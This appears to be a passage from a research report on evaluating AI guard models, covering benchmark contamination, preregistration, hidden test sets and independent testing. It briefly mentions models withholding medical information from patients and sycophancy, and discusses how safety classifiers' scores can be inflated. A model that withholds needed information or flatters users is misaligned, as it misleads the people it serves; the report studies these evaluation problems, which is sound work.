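The mix of harmful and safe prompts explains nearly all of the larger Llama Guard 3's fall in accuracy. Its recall was low on both sets, at about 22% on the public prompts and 19% on the new ones. The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's fall, because that model was about equally accurate on harmful and safe public prompts. Its recall dropped from 91% to about 30%.

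The size of the fall in accuracy is also a poor way to choose a guard. A program that flagged half of prompts at random would score about 50% on both sets and show no fall. One that flagged everything would rise from 62% to 93%. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 or the smaller Llama Guard 3 may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard when new kinds of attack are likely. But both handled only about 65% of safe prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard. The new set has only ten safe prompts, which is too few to compare false alarms.

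The result for Granite Guardian 3.2 is uncertain for another reason. According to the study, it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. Its answers to the other 38% or so must have counted as neither, so its accuracy partly measures how often its output could be read as a verdict.

### What caused the fall?

Contamination could explain why guards do worse on the new prompts, but so could difficulty. Young wrote the new prompts to be harder to recognize as harmful, so a guard could do worse on them even if it had never seen a public test item. It might also have learned the style of public benchmarks without learning any particular item, or its developers' policy might not cover some of the new prompts. Although the abstract is worded more strongly, Young acknowledges most of this in the limitations section, writing that the study can't prove contamination and that the gap could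 reflect a different kind of prompt, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in ability.

Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8% when Young wrapped the test prompts in seven different instruction templates. Young takes this as a sign that the guard has learned general safety concepts, but it doesn't rule out contamination. The test prompts themselves stayed the same, so a guard that had memorized them could be just as stable.

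The study shows that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on harder ones. Whatever causes the gap, it matters to a buyer who expects harder prompts. The study can't show how much of Qwen3Guard's 91.0% was undeserved.

To isolate the effects of reuse and contamination, researchers would need new items as hard as the old ones. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet studies show how to approximate this. For WildGuardTest, researchers would generate new prompts by the original method, give annotators the original instructions, apply the same rules for dropping disputed items, and keep the same share of harmful prompts. They would then run old and new guards on both test sets.

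Guards released before the original benchmark can serve as a control, since their developers could not have trained on its items or adapted to its scores. If those guards lose three points on the new set, the new items are probably a little harder. If newer guards lose eight, the extra five points are the best estimate of how much reuse and contamination together raised their scores. Separating the two requires further work, such as searching the training data for copies of test items, which only the developers can do if the data isn't public.

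Such a study would need a fairly large new test set. If a guard's accuracy is near 90%, a study with 1,700 old and 1,700 new items would have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 2.9 percentage points. With 446 of each, the drop would have to be about 5.6 points for the same chance of detection.

Benchmark makers can avoid most of this work by collecting twice as many items as they plan to publish and holding back a random half. The two halves then differ only by chance, as Kaggle's public and private parts usually do. A later gap in scores between them can't come from a change in the annotators or the source of the prompts.

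## What does registering the plan in advance achieve?

Preregistration means publishing a dated evaluation plan before anyone knows the results. For a paper on a safety classifier, the plan would name the benchmarks, baselines, settings and statistical tests. Readers can then compare it with the finished paper to see which results the team planned, which it added later, and which it planned but didn't report.

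If a new guard is exactly as good as its baseline, ten independent analyses would have a 40% chance of showing at least one significant difference. Committing to one analysis in advance keeps that chance at 5%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance for ten would be between 5% and 40%.

Developers who register a plan can still explore their data and change their minds, as long as they say which results were unplanned. Registration doesn't fix a bad plan, so a team that commits to a benchmark with poor labels will get a misleading score even if it follows the plan exactly. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about machine learning in general, warns that registration doesn't guarantee that a study measures what it is meant to measure. The post adds that fixing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. A guard team could avoid that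 by registering only the evaluation and leaving the training open.

### How reporting standards differ

Reporting standards specify what researchers should disclose about an evaluation, usually after they have finished it. A team can report that it used a threshold of 0.5, for example, but readers have to trust that it didn't try 0.4 and 0.6 first.

The largest effort of this kind is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathers published results into standard records covering 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, outside parties reported 16.6% of these settings and developers reported none. When several organizations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

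Reuel and colleagues collect only information likely to appear in published documents, so they leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding-site page by the developer of a tool for dating such commitments, reports that the preregistration field in Evaluation Cards was filled in for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks. The developer has an interest in a low number, and the field may be empty partly because the software had no source for that information. Still, registration is probably uncommon.

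*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts, is narrower. It covers what developers should disclose about tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to preregistration in AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that it released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. Objectives and benchmarks are chosen before there are any results, and according to the funding page, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider publishing item-level results as well as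 averages, which would let readers run the paired tests that guard papers omit.

### PREP-Eval

The most detailed proposal for registering AI evaluations is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026). It has six phases:

1. Set the goals, including what would count as success and how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. Choose the evaluation methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it in a repository that records the date.
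4. Run pilots, then collect the full data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis, check its assumptions and look into unexpected patterns.
6. Draw conclusions and file a final report next to the original plan, with an explanation of every deviation.

Registration comes at the end of the third phase, before the pilots, so Carro and colleagues expect plans to change. They suggest keeping successive versions in a system such as GitHub. The plan can also stay private or go only to a review board, but then the public can't check the paper against it.

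Carro and colleagues base their case for the protocol partly on system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. They looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Flash. The cards gave very little information about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, or whether they had run others and left them out. When developers did justify a benchmark, they usually cited its popularity.

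Registering the plan in advance would solve part of the problem of selective reporting. If a developer's plan lists twelve benchmarks and the system card reports nine, anyone can ask about the other three. But a developer who runs a thirteenth benchmark without listing it can still drop the result unnoticed.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples. Five apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the examples can't show whether the protocol changes what researchers conclude. One example compares two face recognition systems and lists five performance measures, including accuracy, sensitivity and F-score. Unless such a plan also names a main measure, researchers can still put the most favorable one in the abstract.

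### Three registered studies

The three studies below show how registration works in practice on closely related problems. None of them tests a guard model, and the first two are both by David Gringras.

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without three scaffolds (the software around a model), and scored 60,112 answers. He registered a two-point equivalence margin in advance. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Without a registered margin, Gringras could have presented these results as either a safety problem or reassuring, whichever he preferred. The third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

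The scoring method often mattered more than the scaffold. Asking the models the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on a bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A language model graded the open-ended answers, while software extracted the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps reflect differences in grading as well as question format. Gringras also found that using a list of keywords to detect refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. If he had registered that rule, he could have followed his plan exactly and still published the wrong conclusions.

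The plan contained one serious mistake. The items Gringras registered as a sycophancy test turned out to measure factual recall. He registered a replacement in an addendum and kept the original items as a control with no safety content. Without this record, readers would know he had swapped benchmarks only if he chose to mention it.

The second study, *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), departed from its plan in a more awkward way. It tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Gringras registered 60 clinical scenarios, 44 of which form 22 pairs that present the same case once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Answers are scored from 0 to 4, with higher scores for leaving out more of what the user needs. In the main analysis, the five models he could compare scored on average 0.38 points worse with patients than with doctors.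 A different judge, whose scores agreed with a physician's about as well as two physicians agreed with each other, put the gap at 0.22 (interval 0.10 to 0.36).

The registration ruled out using pilot data in the analysis, because researchers may have shaped their plans around it. Yet 540 of the 785 scores behind the main result (69%) came from a pilot, which Gringras discloses as a deviation. The second judge's result makes it less likely that the gap is an accident of those scores, but a reader who trusts only what was planned should give the 0.38 much less weight.

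*IatroBench* also shows why a plan needs a rule for missing answers. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had reached the output limit. If these blanks get the worst possible score, GPT-5.2 appears to treat doctors worse than patients. Leaving them out, as the registration required, gives a gap of 0.41 in doctors' favor. The same choice arises when a guard's output can't be read as a verdict.

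### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers can register a plan for a clinical trial before the data exist, but with a language model that is already available, they can run the experiment first and register afterward. To avoid this problem, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released.

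Registering the plan in advance is meant to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which any effect would be false. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change the participants' diets, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

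The researchers tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, settings and format, on 14 existing models. A configuration counted as a hack if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. They registered all 11 configurations on March 25, 2026, and later ran them on six new models. The first, Grok 4.20, came out six days after the registration and served as the main test.

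Seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is wide, from 49% to 97%. The researchers disclose that GPT 5.4 was missing from the registered list of existing models. To check whether this mattered, we can use the published scores for GPT 5.3, the last model on the list. Five hacks had worked on it, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

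Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks on the review task and 32 of 44 on the diary task failed on the next model, or about 73% in each case. On the diary task, 44 of 184 usable results (24%) counted as hacks, and 12 of those 44 hacks (27%) worked again on the next model. A configuration that worked as a hack on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, so searching for one gained the researcher almost nothing once the model changed, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve.

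But most of the hacks were weak. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so many of these hacks were probably noise. The researchers calculated that a one-sided test on 100 items becomes significant only at 59%. Two of the 184 results reached that level, and neither did so again on the next model. The study is encouraging about small, accidental effects but provides little evidence about strong ones.

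The protocol also has to confirm true effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second measurement with the same model.

### A registration for a guard paper

A useful plan for a guard paper can fit on one page. This example is for a hypothetical team that has built a guard for prompts and collected its own test set.

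| Field | Plan |
|---|---|
| Status | Three annotators have labeled the test prompts. Nobody has run a model on them. |
| Main claim | The new guard catches more harmful prompts than each baseline at a false positive rate of about 5%. |
| Primary benchmark and metric | 650 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, each from its own template. The metric is recall. |
| Baselines | Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard 8B, in the versions available today, with their developers' published prompts. |
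| Threshold rule | For every model, the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of 1,000 other safe prompts. No other tuning on this data. |
| Label mapping | A prompt's score is the probability that the model gives to its harmful label. For Qwen3Guard, add the probability of "controversial". |
| Sample size | Enough for 80% power to detect a 5-point gap in recall. |
| Family of tests | Three McNemar tests on the harmful prompts, one per baseline, with Holm's correction at 5%. |
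| Exclusions | Prompts on which no two annotators agreed are already out. Rerun an unreadable answer once, then count it as not flagged. If a model flags more than 7% of the safe test prompts, report its recall but draw no conclusion from it. |
| Other results | F1 on the seven usual public prompt sets, reported in full and labeled exploratory. Publish every model's verdict on every item. |

The sample size comes from the formula for paired tests. Holm's strictest threshold for three tests is 0.05/3, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.39. If two guards disagree on 15% of harmful prompts, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 620 harmful prompts. The 7% rule allows for chance in setting the thresholds. A model whose threshold was set on 1,000 safe prompts would by chance flag more than 7% of another 1,000 safe prompts only about 2% of the time.

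A registered rule can still be unfair. In Ovalle and colleagues' test at a 5% false positive rate, Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful requests when controversial content counted as safe, so the label mapping above might lower its score by a few points. A reviewer who saw the plan in advance could ask the team to run Qwen3Guard with both mappings and compare the new guard with the better result. After publication, the same objection would probably come too late to change the headline result.

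### Objections

Researchers often worry that registration discourages exploration, since many good findings are unplanned. Carro and colleagues reply that a plan restricts nothing and only makes clear which decisions came first. They accept any deviation that the researchers can explain clearly. This seems right for exploration, but it is lenient for the main claim, because a motivated team can explain almost any deviation. It would be better to also report the planned analysis, whenever that is still possible, so that readers can compare it with the analysis that replaced it.

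Registration also takes work, but Carro and colleagues argue that a team would have to do most of it later anyway, and that planning can reveal a shortage of data before the experiment is run. The invented team, for example, would learn that the 78 harmful responses in XSTest-Resp are far too few for its purpose. Carro and colleagues concede that the protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines and for routine evaluations whose methods are already standard. Guard developers share many benchmarks but not a threshold rule or a way of averaging, so their evaluations don't fit the second exception well.

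A more serious problem for guards is that a team can run its model on a public benchmark such as WildGuardTest, see that it wins, and then register the comparison. Carro and colleagues suggest that public feedback on a plan discourages this, since reviewers may ask for changes that make the earlier run useless. That works only if someone reviews the plan and can require the changes.

Registering a plan for a future model is a stronger safeguard, but it suits outsiders better than developers. Thomas and colleagues rely on a company with no stake in the study to release the next model. A guard developer builds the next model and can train it toward the registered benchmark. Registering before training ends would still stop the developer from picking benchmarks by their scores. An independent group could register a comparison for the next guard that anyone else releases, identified by a rule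 such as "the first open-weight guard for English prompts that gives a score for each item". A developer can instead register new test items that nobody has run, as the invented team did.

Models also change quickly, so a plan written in January may name baselines that nobody uses by June. Thomas and colleagues' template asks researchers to define eligible models precisely enough for a stranger to apply the rule, and to say in advance what happens if a model disappears or a new family arrives. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model from four large providers. The wait could be longer for guards, especially under a narrow rule.

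The hardest objection to answer is that nobody checks compliance. A team could privately register ten plans and publish only the one that worked, which brings back the 40% chance of a false finding from the start of this section. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after a set period. These measures make this harder, but a date stamp still can't prove that nobody ran the experiment earlier. Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions require medical researchers to register clinical trials and get their plans approved in advance. Guard developers face no such requirement. Conferences could ask for a link to the plan and have a reviewer compare it with the paper, which would take a few minutes for a one-page plan.

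## Do hidden test sets and outside testers solve the problem?

Registering a plan still leaves the developer in charge of the evaluation. An outside group could run it instead, on items that the developer has never seen. People often treat this as a single remedy, but it combines three properties, and a test can have any of them without the others:

- An independent tester has no model of its own in the comparison, so it has less reason to pick favorable benchmarks, tune one model more than the rest, or leave out a bad result.
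- Hidden items are ones that developers cannot see, so developers can't train on them or check each new version of a guard against them.
- New items did not exist when developers built the models, so no training set can contain them. They lose this advantage as soon as developers can train the next models on them.

None of these properties makes a small test set more precise or corrects a wrong label.

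### Independent tests on public data

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, produced the broadest independent test. In *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) compared 13 models on 40 datasets. Of these, 35 came from earlier work, and anyone could download them. The other five were new at release. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 existing English prompts, and the fifth consists of 22,000 responses that an uncensored model wrote to existing harmful prompts. Bassani and Sanchez share these five only with researchers who give a good reason, but a guard developer could qualify, so none of the 40 datasets is really hidden.

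Tests built from public items can still favor models trained on data from the same source. Two of the models were trained on ToxicChat's training data, and both scored 0.82 on its test data, while the best of the other guards scored 0.68. Bassani and Sanchez mark such scores with an asterisk, which many developers do not do.

An independent tester must also make choices that affect the ranking. Mistral-7B, a general chat model, scored 0.804 on the pooled English prompts with its developer's moderation instructions. With the policy written for the guard MD-Judge, it scored 0.856, compared with MD-Judge's 0.861. If Bassani and Sanchez had tried only the developer's instructions, MD-Judge's lead would have appeared to be nearly six points instead of half a point.

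The GuardBench leaderboard ranks 15 guards by the average of six F1 scores, one for English responses and five for the same prompts in five languages. MD-Judge does poorly on the translations and ranks eleventh. Averaging only the two English scores would put it fifth. IBM's Granite Guardian models hold the first four places either way.

In IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, a developer is pleased that the models did well on "benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". This is an advantage over a developer's own table of results, because IBM can't have chosen a model version by its score on data it never ran. The article also overstates the novelty of five of the datasets by calling them "completely new", since they are translations of old prompts.

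GuardBench does reduce sampling error. With about 31,000 prompts, 61% of them harmful, an F1 near 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3 points if the prompts are independent. The real interval is probably wider, since the prompts in three source datasets were written from templates.

### When a guard maker is a partner

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a smaller comparison, made in partnership with Nvidia. Four of the 15 models it compares are Nvidia's. One of those four came out on June 4, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026).

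Each model classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming. The comparison doesn't cover responses. The headline figure is the average of the F1 scores on the three sets, weighted equally. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, and concludes that no single guard is best for every product.

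The disclosures are good in most respects. Artificial Analysis discloses the partnership at the top and states that it did the analysis independently. It prints the instructions it gave to every model, including the policies it wrote for guards that require them. It labels the two general chat models in the comparison as exploratory baselines. But it doesn't say whether Nvidia paid for the work or helped choose the datasets.

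The write-up gives no confidence intervals either. If a guard had F1 scores of 0.89 on WildGuardTest, 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.87 on XSTest, with about as many misses as false alarms on each, its average would have a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points by the approximate formula for F1. ToxicChat contributes the most uncertainty despite being the largest set, because only about 7% of its prompts are toxic. All three datasets are public and date from 2023 or 2024, so the comparison does not protect against contamination or adaptive reuse.

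### When the tester sells guards

HiveTrace publishes guard models, offers monitoring for AI products and runs a leaderboard of guards. Its *Methodology* defines the score on each dataset as the harmonic mean of recall and the share of safe items allowed. Unlike F1, this score doesn't change with the share of harmful items. The company then combines the scores so that one bad result lowers the total sharply. It warns that it publishes no intervals or sample sizes, so small differences in rank may not be statistically significant. Without those figures, readers can't work out which differences are small enough to ignore.

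A tester's own data can change a guard's score and rank. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), by the company's researchers, compared their guard with 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks. The guard came third, with an overall score of 0.743. Three of the groups were internal sets that the team had written and used during development. Without them, the guard scored 0.715 and fell to fifth. Because the score is a geometric mean, these figures imply that the guard averaged about 0.91 on the internal groups.

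Oblakov and colleagues also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development began and ran the finished guard on them once. It flagged 40 of the 71 safe responses, a false positive rate of 56% (interval 45% to 67%). The rate for responses had been 4% and 19% on two of the three development sets. The reserved responses are unusual because they continue role-play from attempts to trick a chatbot, so the gap doesn't measure how much the team had overfitted. The guard missed 9% of the harmful requests in the reserved set, compared with 11% and 21% on the same two development sets. Still, a buyer would want to know about the 56% rate, and the team found it only by testing on data it hadn't used during development.

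White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* is another benchmark from a company that makes guards. White Circle released it alongside two of its own, which it says outperform ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tools on all key measures. According to the *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* (2025), other developers run the test themselves and upload the results for validation, so they can test as many versions of a guard as they like and submit only the best one. GuardBench has the same weakness, because its software is public and Bassani invites developers who want to submit results to get in touch.

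### Hidden prompts for chatbots

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests chatbots, not safety classifiers, with prompts that developers cannot see. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* reports that suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as needed, which MLCommons then split into a public practice set and a hidden official set. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language.

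According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a developer can run the practice prompts repeatedly, either offline with an open grader such as Llama Guard or online with the private grader that MLCommons uses for the official test. When the model is ready, the developer asks for an official run on the hidden prompts. The guide states no limit on the number of official runs. The public demo set of 1,200 prompts probably comes from the practice set. The guide calls it a random sample of the official test, but its own table lists the official prompts as confidential.

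MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow developers to publish only official results, and to compare them only with results for the same version and language. This stops a company from advertising its best practice run, but also stops a critic from publishing an unofficial run that contradicts the official grade.

MLCommons accepts combinations of models, so a developer could submit a chatbot with a guard attached, but the result would apply to the pair, not the guard alone. The grader checks for harmful responses, so a guard that blocked every message would probably do very well. A hidden test for guards would also need safe prompts and a reliable label for each item.

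| Test | Independent of guard makers? | Hidden items? | New items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | Yes | No | Translations and responses based on older prompts |
| Artificial Analysis | Partly, since Nvidia is a partner | No | No |
| Oblakov and colleagues | No | Three of 19 groups are internal | One reserved set, outside the ranking |
| CircleGuardBench | No | No | Disguised versions of harmful requests |
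| AILuminate (chatbots) | Run by an industry consortium | Yes | Written for the benchmark, with renewal planned |

No test of guards in the table is at once hidden, independent and regularly renewed, and such a test doesn't seem to exist yet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* had an independent tester and new prompts, but it was a single study.

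### Keeping items new and hidden

A tester can use dates to show that items are new. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, accepts only contest problems dated after March 2, 2026, 30 days after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison (January 31). The researchers also put canary strings in their private tasks, which are unusual sequences of characters that a model should be able to reproduce only if it has seen the task. They didn't check whether the models could reproduce them, and they concede that a list of cutoff dates can't rule out every kind of exposure. For a guard, a tester would need two cutoff dates, one for the underlying language model and one for the safety data added later.

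Test sets need a continuing supply of new items. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan for refreshing AILuminate's prompts, with quality measures for each prompt and for the whole set, a wide range of contributors, and records that others can audit. Refreshing the items makes results harder to compare, because a guard tested on this year's items and a rival tested on last year's have taken different tests. The tester can rerun the older guards on the new items, which is easy when their weights are public.

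Open weights also make it easy to keep items hidden, since the tester can run the guard on its own computers. The company that runs a closed moderation service receives every prompt. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a solution that Google tried with a Gemini chat model. The model processes the prompts in a sealed computing environment that hides the weights from the evaluator and the prompts from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that two outside groups ran the tests, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

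The same arrangement should work for a closed guard model, but outsiders need to trust the technology. The sealed environment ran on Google's own cloud, and OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, lists Google among its early funders.

### Asking developers to forecast

Even a good hidden test covers only the items in it, and a guard in use will meet many other kinds of text. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests testing how well developers can predict what happens on new material. Chan, who wrote the proposal for the research organization GovAI, calls this a prediction evaluation. In his main example, a regulator runs one before approving a model:

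1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator builds further tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a description of these tests but cannot run the model on them.
4. The developer predicts, for each test, whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

If the predictions are hardly better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or delay the release. Making a forecast differs from registering a plan, as in *PREP-Eval*, because researchers commit to a result rather than a method.

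Asking a developer to predict whether a guard will catch each prompt would be a poor test. If the guard catches 90% of harmful prompts, a developer who always predicts "caught" will be right about 90% of them without any insight. A better test would be to describe 20 new groups of prompts, such as medical questions about overdoses or threats written in slang, and ask the developer for an 80% range for the guard's error rate on each. If the ranges are well calibrated, about 16 of the 20 should contain the measured rate. If the groups are also independent, 11 or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time.

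Very wide ranges would always pass, so the grading also has to reward narrow ones. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, which for guards could include the published benchmark scores. A forecast based on two of HiveTrace's development sets might have put the false positive rate on responses between 4% and 19%, far below the 56% on the reserved set.

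Chan himself raises the objection that a developer could simply run more tests and skip the predictions. This objection is strong for guards because they run so quickly. The slowest in Oblakov and colleagues' 15-model comparison took about a quarter of a second per item, so it could classify 1,500 prompts in about six minutes. Most of the work is in labeling the prompts, and a prediction evaluation needs those labels too. Forecasts therefore make most sense as an addition to a hidden test that someone is already running, where they require almost no extra work.

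Forecasts could also create bad incentives. Overestimating a guard's recall is more dangerous than underestimating it, but if a regulator punishes only overestimates, developers will forecast low. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind the forecasts or penalizing developers who are consistently too pessimistic.

### Labels, policies, attempts and money

Hidden labels are hard to check. Oblakov and colleagues keep their evaluation sets and code internal, so outsiders can't tell whether the 40 flagged responses were safe. A tester can let an outside auditor relabel a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor disagrees with 15 of 300 labels, the disagreement rate for the whole set is probably between 3% and 8%. The tester can also publish old items, with their labels, when it replaces them.

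Secrecy also makes it harder to find errors in how a tester runs the model. Oblakov and colleagues scored their own guard on the same 945 responses with two test programs and got F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.671. The second program counted 15 more false alarms and one more miss, which lowered F1 this much because only 61 of the responses are harmful. Developers should therefore be able to use public practice items to check how a tester runs their guard before the official run.

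Each test also applies one policy, and hiding the items makes it harder to notice when a guard was built for a different one. The tester should at least publish the policy. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to check whether a guard can follow a policy supplied at the time of use, which would suit guards like Iris but not those with fixed categories. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for Mozilla.ai's collection of guard scores, describes a more modest safeguard, software that compares two scores only if they have the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test program.

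Repeated submissions leak information about hidden items, at the rates described for adaptive reuse. Limiting attempts helps, as long as a company can't get around the limit with extra accounts. For open guards, a better rule is for the tester to accept no submissions and instead download each public release and test it once. For models tested before release, Arena, which ranks chatbots, requires the company to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

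Finally, testers need money and access, and often get both from the companies they test. A published testing policy makes favoritism easier to spot. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI reasoning, publishes how it selects systems, tests them and reports the results so that outsiders can hold it to account. A tester with a sponsor in the comparison could go further by choosing the datasets, metric and baselines before the sponsor sees any scores, and promising to publish the results whatever they are. Registering this plan in advance works well here because an outside tester has less reason to break its own plan, and the sponsor can't quietly change it.
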